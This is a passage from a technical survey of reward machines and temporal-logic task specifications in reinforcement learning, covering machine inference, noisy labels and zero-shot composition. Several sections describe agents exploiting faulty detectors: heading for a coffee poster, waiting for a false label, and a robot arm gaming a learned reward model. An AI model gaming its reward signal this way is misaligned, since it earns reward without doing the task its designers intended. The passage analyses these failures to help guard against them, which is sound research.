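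They tested the method in the cookie domain and two similar environments with hidden symbols or keys. The learned machines led to an optimal policy in the cookie domain and a nearly optimal one in the symbols task. In the keys task, which requires remembering where two keys are, the version with copied experiences did considerably better than the version without them. Four neural-network baselines made little progress in any environment, although three had built-in memory and the fourth received the last ten observations. The plots compared the baselines' best runs with the median run using a learned machine, which favoured the baselines. The baselines also received the labelling function's output. However, the researchers had chosen propositions that name the relevant events, such as pressing the button, and the labelling function made no errors.

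The search can fail when an event changes probabilities without changing what is possible. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe an agent that has to move up to a cookie while an invisible force usually pushes it down, unless the agent has pressed a button that switches the force off. A perfect machine needs only to track whether the force is on, but the same sets of propositions can follow each other whether it is on or off. Tracking the force therefore doesn't improve the search objective, so the search doesn't favor the perfect machine.

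### Separate machines for rewards and transitions

A single machine has to track both what affects the reward and what affects the next observation. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) splits this work between two machines. In its example, an agent has to visit a toilet in a locked room, which it needs a key to enter, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest reward machine has two states, for before and after the toilet. It doesn't record whether the agent has the key, so an agent in the corridor can't predict whether the door will open. A transition machine records whether the agent has the key and outputs the next observation instead of a reward. The agent then learns from its observation and the states of both machines.

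One algorithm infers both machines from a fixed set of traces. It builds a tree with a state for every sequence of labels in the data, then tries to merge pairs of states. A merge fails if the same observation and action have different outputs in the two states, or if it forces a later merge that fails. The algorithm returns the smallest correct machine if the data cover every state and transition and contain a conflicting output for any two histories that lead to different states.

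Wu and colleagues compared its running time with a method based on hidden Markov models and one based on integer linear programming:

| Grid | Merging states | Hidden Markov model | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.3 seconds | 104 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 seconds | over 6,000 seconds | about 5,500 seconds |
| 5 × 5 | 56.1 seconds | timed out | timed out |

On a 25 × 25 grid with 1,000 traces, the method took about seven minutes and found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two. Q-learning with these machines converged to the optimal policy. The method infers the transition machine first and adds its state to the observations. Without this addition, the reward machine had 218 states, because it had to encode hidden changes in the environment as well as the task.

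The method assumes that every action has a fixed outcome in each hidden state. That excludes the cookie domain, where pressing the button has a random result. In such an environment, two runs with indistinguishable histories can have different outputs, and the merging test would wrongly treat the difference as evidence of separate states. Wu and colleagues suggest probabilistic automata as a possible extension.

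### Inference from an expert's behaviour

The methods so far use observed rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward from the behaviour of an agent that already acts well. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) applies this idea to an expert whose rewards and machine states are hidden. The learner knows the environment's transition probabilities, the labels and an upper limit on the number of machine states. For every environment state and every sequence of labels up to a certain length, it also knows how likely the expert is to take each action. The expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so it takes every action with some probability but favours better ones.

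Suppose the expert is in the same corridor after two different histories. After {coffee} it mostly walks towards the office, while after {} it mostly walks towards the coffee machine. The two histories must lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues give every such pair to a SAT solver as a constraint and look for the smallest machine that satisfies them all. They then use a standard inverse method to find rewards that make the expert's policy optimal.

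If the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u, sequences of length |S| × u² are provably long enough to find a machine that induces the same behaviour as the true one. For a patrol of four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid, this length is 16 × 4² = 256. In the experiment, sequences of length 6 were enough, and the solver found exactly six solutions, all of them the true machine with its states renamed. The guarantee assumes that the learner knows the action probabilities exactly. With real demonstrations, the learner would have to estimate them from a limited number of runs, and a chance difference between two estimates could create a false constraint.

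*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes the need for labels. The learner still knows the environment's model and the expert's action probabilities, which are now given for sequences of environment states. The SAT solver must determine which states share a label as well as the machine's transitions. Sequences of the same length are sufficient in theory, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. For the patrol task, sequences of length 9 already produced 414 million constraints.

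Their active version queries the expert about only a few sequences. It samples machines that fit all short sequences, then looks for a pair of longer sequences that lead to the same state in half of the sampled machines and to different states in the other half. If the expert acts differently after the two sequences, the machines that end in the same state must be wrong. If the expert acts the same, the learner can't eliminate either half, because two machine states can lead to the same behaviour.

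On the patrol task, the active version reduced 1,152 candidates to the correct set in 29 of 30 trials, using sequences of up to 13 states. It made a large difference to the resources needed:

| Method | Constraints | Memory for constraints | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences up to length 9 | 414 million | 24.76 GB | about 2 hours |
| Selected sequences up to length 13 | 292,000 | 0.147 GB | about 1 hour |

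In a warehouse task, a robot had to alternate between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. With 100 machines in the sample, the active version found the correct solution in all 15 trials. Random questions produced no useful constraints, even with sequences of length 20. Both environments had only 16 cells, yet an exhaustive search took two hours, which suggests that larger grids will be hard.

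The method recovers labels without names. It can group the four cells of the danger zone, but it can't determine that they are dangerous rather than, say, cold. The labels also apply only to individual cells of that grid, so a person or a separate model would have to identify similar places in another warehouse.

### What the data leave undetermined

Renaming states or labels doesn't change the task, but other ambiguities do. In one of the 2025 experiments by Shehab and colleagues, a robot had to arrange blocks in configuration a and then b without passing through d. Reaching b correctly gave a reward of 1 on every later step, while passing through d gave 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affected its reward, so it acted at random and behaved identically after success and failure. With four machine states allowed, as in the true machine,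 the solver found over 1,000 consistent ways to arrange the transitions. The smallest machine that fitted had three states. It explains the robot's behaviour perfectly, but it could mislead someone who read it to find out what counts as success.

A learner can also miss a step of the task if the environment makes that step unavoidable. If the only way into the office leads past the coffee machine, and every agent collects coffee on the way, a one-state reward machine that gives 1 for entering the office fits all the rewards, however many runs the learner sees. In a building with a second entrance, the same reward machine would wrongly reward an agent for arriving without coffee.

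Prohibitions are especially easy to miss. Suppose a learner observes a thousand coffee deliveries in which nobody steps on a decoration. A machine that forbids stepping on decorations and one that ignores them both reproduce every reward. A search for the smallest machine favours the second, since the prohibition requires an extra state to record the breakage. To learn from rewards that breaking a decoration cancels the reward for delivery, the agent has to break one, deliver the coffee and receive nothing. This is acceptable in a simulator, but it defeats the purpose of the rule when even one violation would do too much harm.

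Demonstrations can provide indirect evidence. If an expert takes a detour around a decoration, that cell is probably undesirable, but the detour is consistent with either a small penalty or an absolute prohibition. If the decorations are far from any useful route, there may be no detour. In the warehouse experiment, the learner could recover the danger zone because it had access to the expert's action probabilities even after histories that passed through the zone. Recordings of a careful human driver contain few or no such histories.

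A designer who already knows a prohibition can supply it instead of having the agent infer it from data. Toro Icarte and colleagues cite Neider and colleagues (2021), who incorporate such knowledge when inferring a reward machine. In the errand example, the designer could write the rule about decorations by hand and let the agent infer only the order of coffee and office, which it can learn without breaking anything.

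## Deciding whether an event has happened

A reward machine reads only the output of the labelling function, so a wrong label can lead to a wrong machine state and a wrong reward, even if the machine itself is correct. In a grid world, the labelling function can look up each cell on a map. A self-driving car has no such map, and *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) points out that the car has to decide from noisy or obstructed sensors whether a pedestrian is crossing or the light is red.

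### Three kinds of failure

A machine can reward a run that fails the task for three different reasons:

| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector makes an error | The robot passes a water cooler, and the labelling function returns *coffee* | Compare the labels with the facts in a sample of runs |
| The proposition is the wrong one | The robot is at a coffee machine, so *coffee* is true, but the machine is out of beans | Ask people whether the rewarded runs achieved what they wanted |
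| The agent exploits the detector | The robot learns that a poster of a coffee machine produces the label *coffee*, and goes there in every run | Check the labels again in runs of the trained agent |

To handle a coffee machine that is out of beans, the designer needs a different proposition, such as "the cup is full". A more accurate detector doesn't help, because the label is already correct.

An agent can learn to exploit a detector error that looked harmless in tests before training. Suppose a poster makes the detector falsely report coffee in one cell out of 1,000. A randomly wandering agent gets a false label on about 0.1 per cent of its steps, so the detector appears very accurate. But if the labels determine the reward and the poster is closer to the office than the real coffee machine is, the trained agent goes to the poster every time.

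### How one error persists

The machine for the coffee errand has no move from u₁ (has coffee) back to u₀ (no coffee), so one false detection of *coffee* counts as real coffee for the rest of the run. Suppose the detector has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive at each step. The chance of no false positive in 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the machine advances falsely in 64 per cent of such runs. Reducing this to 5 per cent would require a false-positive rate per step of about 0.26 per cent for 20-step runs and about 0.026 per cent for 200-step runs.

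Missing a real coffee event does less damage, since the agent can stay at the coffee machine and get another reading. For the safety condition, misses and false alarms are both serious. If the detector misses a broken decoration, the agent can still collect the full reward. A false alarm ends the run, so a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per step would end 64 per cent of 20-step runs in which the agent breaks nothing.

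One remedy is to advance only after two detections in a row. If errors are independent, this reduces the chance of a false advance in 20 steps from 64 per cent to about 4 per cent. But a detector that mistakes a poster for a coffee machine will probably make the same mistake on the next look. If the agent looks at the same object for all 20 steps, and the detector is either always right or always wrong about it, the chance of a false advance is 5 per cent, with or without the second look. If the agent passes four such objects, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 per cent. Correlated errors cause fewer false advances than independent ones at the same rate, but repeated looks don't correct them. They also recur in the same places, where a learner can find them.

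An agent can exploit independent errors too, by waiting. Suppose it stands on the office doorstep until the detector returns a false *coffee*, then steps inside. With a 5 per cent false-positive rate and γ = 0.9, the expected discounted return is about 0.31. Fetching real coffee in 13 steps returns 0.9¹², or 0.28, so the agent does better by waiting if the detector determines the reward.

### Tracking the machine state with uncertain labels

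Li and colleagues compared three ways for an agent to estimate the machine state when it has only an unreliable model of the labels. The agents received the true rewards during training but had to act without them afterwards. In their running example, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably distinguish gold from worthless pyrite. It assigns each cell a probability of containing gold.

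The simplest method, which Li and colleagues call Naive, treats the most likely labels as true. For example, one cell contains pyrite, but the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to gold being there. After digging in that cell, the robot is certain that it has gold.

The second method, independent belief updating, keeps a probability for every machine state. If b(v) is the old probability of state v, and P(σ) is the model's probability that σ is the current set of true propositions, the new probability of state u is:

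b′(u) = sum of b(v) × P(σ) over all v and σ with δᵤ(v, σ) = u

Suppose the robot digs repeatedly in a cell where the probability of gold is 0.3. Either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does, so the robot's probability of having gold should stay at 0.3 after the first dig. If the digs are treated as independent, the calculated probability rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 after two digs and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, which is about 0.97 after ten.

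This method also can't withdraw a belief when better evidence arrives. Suppose a blurred image leaves a 50 per cent chance that the robot has collected coffee, and the next image shows clearly that it hasn't. The only move out of u₁ in the errand's machine ends the run, so the probability of u₁ can't fall below 50 per cent while the run continues. Li and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the method can't always represent the correct belief in a partially observable environment.

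The third method, temporal dependency modelling, predicts the machine state from the whole history. For example, a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier inputs, can be trained on histories paired with the true machine states. The network can learn that a second dig in the same cell adds nothing, or that a clear image overrides a blurred one. However, each new reward machine needs its own model, and the training data may contain few examples of rare transitions.

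In the 2024 experiments, the agents behaved very differently depending on the method:

| Environment | Naive | Independent updating | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up pyrite and heads for the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and finishes the chores | stays outside and leaves the chores undone | performs about as well as with true labels |

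In the traffic-light task, the car has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses into the junction. The light is red less than half the time, so Naive predicts that the car has not run a red light. In the kitchen task, each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, and the agent can't check until it enters. Independent updating treats every step outside as new evidence, so its probability that a given chore is done rises to 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98 per cent, after ten steps. Naive rounds the 1/3 down to "not done", which is often wrong but leads the agent to enter the kitchen. These agents learned from true rewards but still behaved badly when the estimate of the machine state was poor.

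In a fourth environment, a simulated robot car had to touch pillars of the right colour. All three methods led to good policies, partly because the car could move closer to a pillar until it had clearly reached it. Across the four environments, the whole-history method matched the learning speed and final performance of an agent with true labels, while agents that ignored the machine's structure made little progress. For the three environments with neural networks, the researchers trained the label models on 2,000 episodes each, with true labels for every step. Such labels may be hard to obtain outside a simulator.

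Li and colleagues also prove that the choice of label model doesn't affect which behaviour is optimal, because the agent could in principle work out all the model's outputs from its own history. A good model only makes the optimal behaviour easier to learn.

*Neural Reward Machines* (2024) makes the reward machine probabilistic. For each observation, a neural network assigns a probability to every symbol, and the machine uses these to compute probabilities for its states and rewards.

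### Learning machines from noisy labels

Most of the inference methods in the previous section look for a machine that fits all the data exactly. With noisy labels, a single false detection can add needless states to the machine or make two traces contradict each other. To address this, Parać, Nodari and colleagues developed the Prob-IRM algorithm in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) and extended it in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026).

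The algorithm first converts each detection into a probability. A sensor's sensitivity is the chance that it detects an event that has happened, and its specificity is the chance that it detects nothing when the event has not happened. In one example, both are 99 per cent, and two of the 108 cells in an office contain coffee machines. When the sensor detects coffee, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent is really at a coffee machine:

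(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) = 0.65

Because coffee machines are rare, about a third of detections are false even with a 99 per cent sensor. With a 95 per cent sensor, 74 per cent are false. These figures assume that the agent is equally likely to be in any cell. A trained agent visits coffee machines more often, and if it spends a tenth of its steps there, only 8 per cent of the 99 per cent sensor's detections are false.

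The 2026 version then samples several definite traces from each noisy one. If *coffee* has a probability of 0.65 at some step, it appears there in about 65 of every 100 samples. ILASP, an inductive logic programming system, searches for the machine that minimizes the length of its rules plus the penalties for the examples it fails to explain. If an extra rule has length 3 and each unexplained trace has a penalty of 1, ILASP adds the rule to explain five traces but not to explain one. The agent uses the resulting machine to learn a policy, and relearns the machine when the agent produces a trace that the current machine probably misclassifies.

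Because the learner tolerates noise, it is even more likely to miss prohibitions. Once the agent has learned to avoid decorations, traces with a breakage become rare, and the learner may treat them as noise. The 2026 version therefore generates extra examples from the current machine, including examples of failure, so that a new machine is less likely to lose what the old one recorded.

The method assumes that the agent always knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded. A human supervisor could provide this information but would have to judge every run. The method also samples each step independently, so correlated errors cause the same problem as in the gold-mining example. If the sensor gives *coffee* a probability of 0.3 on each of ten looks at one poster, 97 per cent of the sampled traces contain at least one coffee event.

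In the 2024 grid-world experiments, agents that learned their machines from noisy labels did about as well as agents with handwritten machines. The 2026 experiments extended this result to continuous environments, where the method also outperformed a recurrent network that learned from the history without a machine.

### Conditions on raw observations

Writing a labelling function for every environment takes work and expert knowledge. Tool-call logs can provide labels for a software agent, and language models can generate labelling code. Other methods start from the agent's observations.

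In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider replace propositions with guards, which are conditions on the numbers in the observation. If the agent observes its coordinates, a guard such as "5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6" can represent an office. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022) uses the same name for a different kind of machine, whose guards can refer to the whole run so far.

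Krug and Neider's LSRM algorithm can also infer the guards. The designer supplies a template, such as a box with an unknown lower and upper limit for each number. As in Xu and colleagues' joint inference method, the agent fits a new machine whenever a reward contradicts its current one. In LSRM, however, a constraint solver finds the limits as well as the transitions and rewards. To stop two guards from applying at once, each guard applies only when its own box condition is true and all the others in that machine state are false.

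LSRM was tested on an office of 15 × 11 cells, a continuous version of it, and a simulated car that had to climb the right hill, almost stop in the valley and then climb the left hill. In the discrete office, LSRM reached the best possible performance. In the continuous environments, it performed well but not optimally, and it has no convergence guarantee when neural networks store the values. The guards it learned in these environments were slightly inaccurate, with one office extending from 4.99995 to 6.0005 instead of from 5 to 6. Ordinary deep Q-learning did worse, even with access to the last 100 observations.

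The method works when individual numbers in the observation have a clear meaning, such as position or speed. Ranges of pixel values would describe a coffee machine poorly, because it can appear anywhere in an image and in any light. The learner also depends on correct rewards from the environment, so something else must already detect whether the agent has reached the office. LSRM spares the designer from writing the labelling function, but it can't correct a reward that depends on a faulty detector.

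### Learning the symbols from labelled runs

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, by Li, Klassen and colleagues, trains an agent without an outside source of reward. The agent first learns a labelling function from recorded runs in which every step is correctly labelled with the propositions that hold. A person can then write any reward machine that uses those propositions, and the agent calculates its own rewards from the labels this function produces.

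Rewards from the machine alone are too rare in some tasks. A robot arm that moves at random almost never picks up a box, so it rarely sees the label change. To guide exploration, the agent also learns from the recordings to estimate, for each proposition, how close a state is to making it true and how close it is to making it false. For "red and triangle" it takes the smaller of the estimates for "red" and "triangle", and for "red or triangle" the larger. If a red circle and a blue triangle are nearby, "red and triangle" gets a high estimate even if there is no red triangle. But the agent uses the estimates only for potential-based shaping, so such errors can slow learning but don't change which policy is optimal.

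The researchers tested the approach in a grid world with coloured shapes and in a simulation of a robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. The grid-world data consisted of 5,000 random runs. For the robot, people operated the arm to record 350 runs, none of which involved more than one box. The comparison included a reward model that was trained on the same recordings to predict the reward for each task directly. These are average returns under the true labels, with the best recorded run for reference:

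| Task | Best recorded run | Learned labels with shaping | Learned labels without shaping | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in a loop | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 |
| Visit red, blue and green objects but no triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Hold up the red box | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up all three boxes in order | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

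The agent learned to pick up three boxes in order, even though no recording showed this, because it had learned what "lifted" means for each box separately. By contrast, the learned reward model gave the robot high rewards for behaviour that earned almost nothing under the true labels. The robot was exploiting a detector, which in this case was a model of the whole task.

The results don't rule out agents exploiting learned labels. Li and colleagues assume that the recordings cover the possible states well enough for the labels to be accurate, and they acknowledge that unclear propositions remain a concern. The correct labels in these experiments came from a handwritten labelling function. The method removes the need for that function during later training, but someone or something still has to label the recordings.

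### Vision-language models as detectors

A vision-language model can answer questions about images, so it may be able to detect events without examples from the environment. In the 2024 study of noisy labels, Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the traffic-light task. They gave it a picture of the grid and asked for the colour of the cell containing the red triangle that represents the car. They used its answers as labels for both the Naive method and independent updating.

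GPT-4o did nearly as well as a model trained on 2,000 labelled episodes, and much better than an untrained network. The score was the log-likelihood of the true machine state, which reflects how much probability a method gives that state. It doesn't measure the false-positive rate per step, which determines how often the machine advances by mistake. Even a 1 per cent rate, independent across steps, would cause at least one false advance in 18 per cent of 20-step runs.

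The test also used simple computer-drawn images and 100 fixed episodes from an agent that acted at random. It therefore measured how well GPT-4o labels ordinary runs, but not whether an agent could learn to find images that GPT-4o mislabels. To test that, researchers would have to train an agent on those labels and compare the rewards it collects with its true success rate, as the robot-arm experiment did for the learned reward model.

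## Composing learned skills to meet new specifications

Most of the agents described so far learn one specification at a time. If the task changes from "coffee, then office" to "mail, then coffee, then office", the agent has to train again, even though it has already learned to reach the coffee machine and the office. Several methods instead train an agent once and then give it new specifications without further training, which researchers call zero-shot generalisation. One design plans over a library of separate skills, while another trains a single policy that takes the specification as an input.

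### Planning a route through a graph of skills

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) developed a planning method called DiRL in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*. Its specification language has four constructions: achieve a condition, ensure that a condition holds throughout, do one task after another, and do either of two tasks. DiRL turns a specification into a graph. Each node stands for a set of environment states, such as all positions at a coffee machine. Each edge is a reach-avoid objective that leads from one set to the next.

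DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge, estimates the policy's success rate p from sample runs, and gives the edge a weight of −ln p. Adding these weights along a route is equivalent to multiplying the success rates, so the route with the lowest total weight has the highest product. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can therefore find this route.

Suppose the agent may bring either coffee or tea to the office:

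| Route | Start to drink | Drink to office | Product | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80 |
| Tea | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.36 + 0.22 = 0.58 |

DiRL chooses tea and succeeds in 56 per cent of runs, whereas an agent that chose the more reliable first step would fetch coffee and succeed in 45 per cent.

DiRL trains an edge's policy only when the search needs that edge's cost. Here it trains the two edges that leave the start, then the edge from coffee to the office. The coffee route has a cost of 0.80, but reaching the tea has a cost of 0.36, so a route through the tea could still have a lower cost, and DiRL also trains the edge from tea to the office. If the step from coffee to the office had a success rate of 0.95, the coffee route would have a cost of 0.16, which is less than the cost of reaching the tea, and DiRL would stop without training that edge.

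Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL on five increasingly long specifications in a simulated building with 16 rooms. DiRL learned good policies for all five, and the number of training steps grew roughly in line with the number of edges. None of the competing methods, which included QRM and HRM, could handle any specification beyond the second. DiRL had the advantage of a simulator that could restart from any state the agent had already visited, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

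### When success rates do not multiply

Multiplying the rates is justified only if the second rate applies to the situations in which the first skill leaves the agent. Suppose the tea is in a kitchen, and the skill for going from there to the office always succeeds from the kitchen's east side but only 60 per cent of the time from its west side. A test that starts equally often on each side gives a rate of 0.8. But if the first skill always brings the agent to the west side, the tea route succeeds in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent of runs, making it worse than the coffee route.

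DiRL avoids this error by training and testing each edge from the states that the earlier policies on the route reach. If the estimated rates are accurate, the product is then a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. The true probability can be higher because a run that misses the coffee can still succeed if the agent passes the tea and then the office.

This solution makes the skills harder to reuse. If a new specification sends the agent to the kitchen by a different route, it may arrive on the other side, where the old success rate no longer applies. The solution also makes edge costs depend on how the agent arrives, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost route only when those costs are fixed. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore describe their search order as a heuristic.

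Unlike DiRL, which starts training only after it receives the specification, GCRL-LTL (Qiu et al., 2023) is a zero-shot method. According to *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024), GCRL-LTL first trains a policy that can pursue any single proposition. When it receives a formula, it searches the formula's Büchi automaton for a suitable sequence of propositions and pursues them one by one.

### Skills that ignore what comes next

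A skill that pursues only the next proposition can ruin the rest of the task. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li et al., 2021) gives an example with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. One room contains a blue and a red square, and the other a blue and a green square. The task is equally likely to be "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". The skill "go to blue" behaves the same way in both cases, so the agent enters the wrong room half the time and can't get out. HRM has the same weakness when its coffee sub-policy always goes to the nearest machine.

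A better search over the propositions doesn't help, because both squares make the same proposition true. The designer could give each blue square its own proposition, and the graph would then contain two routes. But this requires knowing in advance which differences will matter, which is difficult when future specifications are unknown.

### A policy that takes the formula as input

Vaezipoor and colleagues instead give the policy a formula for everything that remains to be done. After each step, their program rewrites the formula to remove the parts the agent has completed, an operation called progression. These formulas are the same ones that served as automaton states for the errand, but the program computes them during the run, without building the automaton.

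The rule for "until" shows how the rewriting works. The formula φ U ψ becomes "either what remains of ψ, or both what remains of φ and φ U ψ itself". Applied to ¬decoration U office, it gives:

| True propositions | What remains | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | false ∨ (true ∧ the same formula), so the formula is unchanged | 0 |
| *office* | true | 1, and the run ends |
| *decoration* | false ∨ (false ∧ the same formula), so false | −1, and the run ends |

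Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that an optimal policy based on the current state and the remaining formula gets as much reward as an optimal policy with access to the whole history. But the method doesn't suit every formula. If the errand includes G ¬decoration, for example, the formula never becomes true, so the agent never gets the reward of 1.

A graph neural network turns the formula into a list of numbers for the policy by passing information between connected nodes, which are the formula's operators and propositions. Before the main training, the network trains in an artificial environment with a single state, where each action makes one proposition true. It can thus learn what formulas mean before the agent has to learn how to move.

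The main tests used LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid with 12 different letters, each in two random cells. Every episode had a new random formula, drawn from a set so large that most test formulas had not occurred in training. Of the two sets used, one contained over 5 × 10³⁹ tasks that required several sequences of letters, such as C-A-B and D-A, which the agent could interleave. The other contained over 970 million tasks with letters to avoid.

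The agent also did well on longer sequences than it had trained on. Its average total reward was 0.98 when sequences grew from at most 5 letters to 15, and 0.99 when avoidance tasks grew from 3 levels to 6. But when the number of avoidance tasks to complete in parallel rose from two to three, the average fell to 0.64. Because this is an average reward rather than a success rate, it could mean that the agent succeeded in 64 per cent of runs and ran out of time in the rest, or that it succeeded in 82 per cent and broke a rule in 18 per cent.

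### A policy that takes an automaton as input

In *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) give the policy an automaton instead of a formula. A graph neural network converts the automaton into 32 numbers, called an embedding. Automata can also express the even-number tasks that LTL can't.

If a task has several conditions, the network receives a separate automaton for each one, which avoids the rapid growth of a combined automaton.

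Any collection of training automata is biased towards certain kinds of task. To address this, Yalcinkaya and colleagues use the fact that every path through any automaton is a series of reach-avoid steps. They generate random chains of these steps, then change some transitions at random to add shortcuts and loops. They first train the network on these automata in a one-state environment like the one for LTL2Action. In LetterWorld, agents completed over 95 per cent of the random tasks after this pretraining, but barely learned the tasks without it.

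One agent trained only on single-stage tasks, with up to five at once, still completed about 90 per cent of tasks from the full random mixture, including ones with several stages. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a PAC guarantee for learning with automata as inputs and a method for producing embeddings that provably allow optimal policies. Such a guarantee can't cover the undiscounted satisfaction probability of every automaton, since Yang and colleagues ruled that out even for the formula F goal.

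### Sequences of reach-avoid steps

DeepLTL, Jackermeier and Abate's method, combines planning with a policy that looks ahead. It translates the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and lists the paths from the current state to an accepting cycle. Each path becomes a sequence of pairs, with one set of labels to reach and another to avoid at each step. For the errand with coffee or tea, there are two sequences:

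- reach coffee and avoid decorations, then reach the office and avoid decorations
- reach tea and avoid decorations, then reach the office and avoid decorations

The agent trains on random sequences and never sees a formula during training. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for reaching something it should avoid. The sequences start short and grow longer, up to three steps in LetterWorld. When a formula arrives, the agent uses its learned value function to score each possible sequence from its current position and follows the best one. It chooses again whenever the automaton state changes. Because the policy receives the whole sequence, it can go to the blue square in the same room as the red one.

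DeepLTL needs only one change to handle endless tasks. For G F a ∧ G F b, the path loops through A and B forever, so DeepLTL repeats the loop a fixed number of times and gives the policy this finite sequence. It treats jumps in the automaton as extra actions, as the single-task methods do. DeepLTL discounts every step, so its policy can choose a fast route over a slower but more reliable one. Jackermeier and Abate accept this because they consider efficiency important in practice.

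They wrote 16 test formulas for three environments: LetterWorld; ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot drives between coloured zones; and FlatWorld, where coloured regions overlap. One of the LetterWorld formulas was F (a ∧ (¬b U c)) ∧ F d. They also tested random tasks with longer sequences in LetterWorld. The success rates were:

| Test | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, five formulas | 41–79% | 82–100% | 97–100% |
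| ZoneEnv, six formulas | 14–93% | 85–89% | 90–98% |
| FlatWorld, five formulas | 7–100% | 0–82% | 86–100% |
| Twelve letters in order | 89% | 93% | 98% |
| Six reach-avoid steps | 13% | 62% | 95% |

LTL2Action's 13 per cent contrasts with the 0.99 reward that Vaezipoor and colleagues reported for avoidance tasks with six levels. The tasks and training runs differed, so a method's score can depend heavily on who trains it and on which tasks.

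Formula length is a poor predictor of difficulty. DeepLTL succeeded in 98 per cent of runs on a formula whose automaton had 656 states, but in only 82 per cent on a short formula that required avoiding five letters at once. Long tasks are still harder if each step can fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the agent completes 12 steps in 89 per cent of runs and 50 steps in 61 per cent.

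In another test, Jackermeier and Abate placed ZoneEnv's zones so that a forbidden blue zone made one of two permitted targets dangerous to reach. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6 per cent of runs, LTL2Action in 50.2 per cent and GCRL-LTL in 9.2 per cent. GCRL-LTL ignores safety conditions when it chooses a route. DeepLTL and the automaton embeddings had similar success rates on small automata in ZoneEnv, but on two automata with 15 and 19 states, DeepLTL's success rates were 92 and 94 per cent, while the embeddings' were 65 and 66 per cent.

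### Back to one step at a time

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, argue that a policy doesn't need the whole sequence of reach-avoid steps. Their method, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the current step, so it never receives an unfamiliar long input, even when the task is long. The agent also learns a separate value for the worst future safety violation and treats avoidance as a constraint, whereas DeepLTL uses a fixed penalty.

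GenZ-LTL also simplifies what the agent observes. The robot in ZoneEnv has a distance sensor for each colour. For each step, the policy needs only the distances to the target colour and to the nearest forbidden zone in each direction, so GenZ-LTL merges the readings into these two sets. If the agent can't complete a step in time, it tries another step that the automaton allows.

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on eight of Jackermeier and Abate's formulas and eight more complex ones. The average success rates were:

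| Formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | Automaton embeddings | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, original | 62% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 98% |
| LetterWorld, more complex | 24% | 65% | 82% | 76% | 95% |
| ZoneEnv, original | 57% | 88% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| ZoneEnv, more complex | 12% | 70% | 70% | 87% | 98% |

These figures come from Guo and colleagues' own runs of all five methods. On the first LetterWorld formula, DeepLTL scored 87 per cent in these runs but 100 per cent in Jackermeier and Abate's paper. One difference is that Guo and colleagues made every policy deterministic, whereas DeepLTL normally samples actions from its learned probabilities. The size of GenZ-LTL's lead is therefore uncertain.

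The difference in safety was clearest on endless tasks, where test runs were ten times as long as a training episode. On three such tasks in ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL broke the safety condition in 3 to 7 per cent of runs, compared with 13 to 39 per cent for DeepLTL and 14 to 40 per cent for GCRL-LTL.

A policy that sees only the current step would still choose the wrong room in the example with locking doors. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy approach can miss a solution that exists. The approach does little harm in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, where the agent can usually turn back after a poor choice and loses only time. On the original ZoneEnv formulas, GenZ-LTL took 255 steps on average in successful runs, compared with 220 for DeepLTL. High success rates in these environments are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would perform on tasks with irreversible choices.

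### What counts as a new specification

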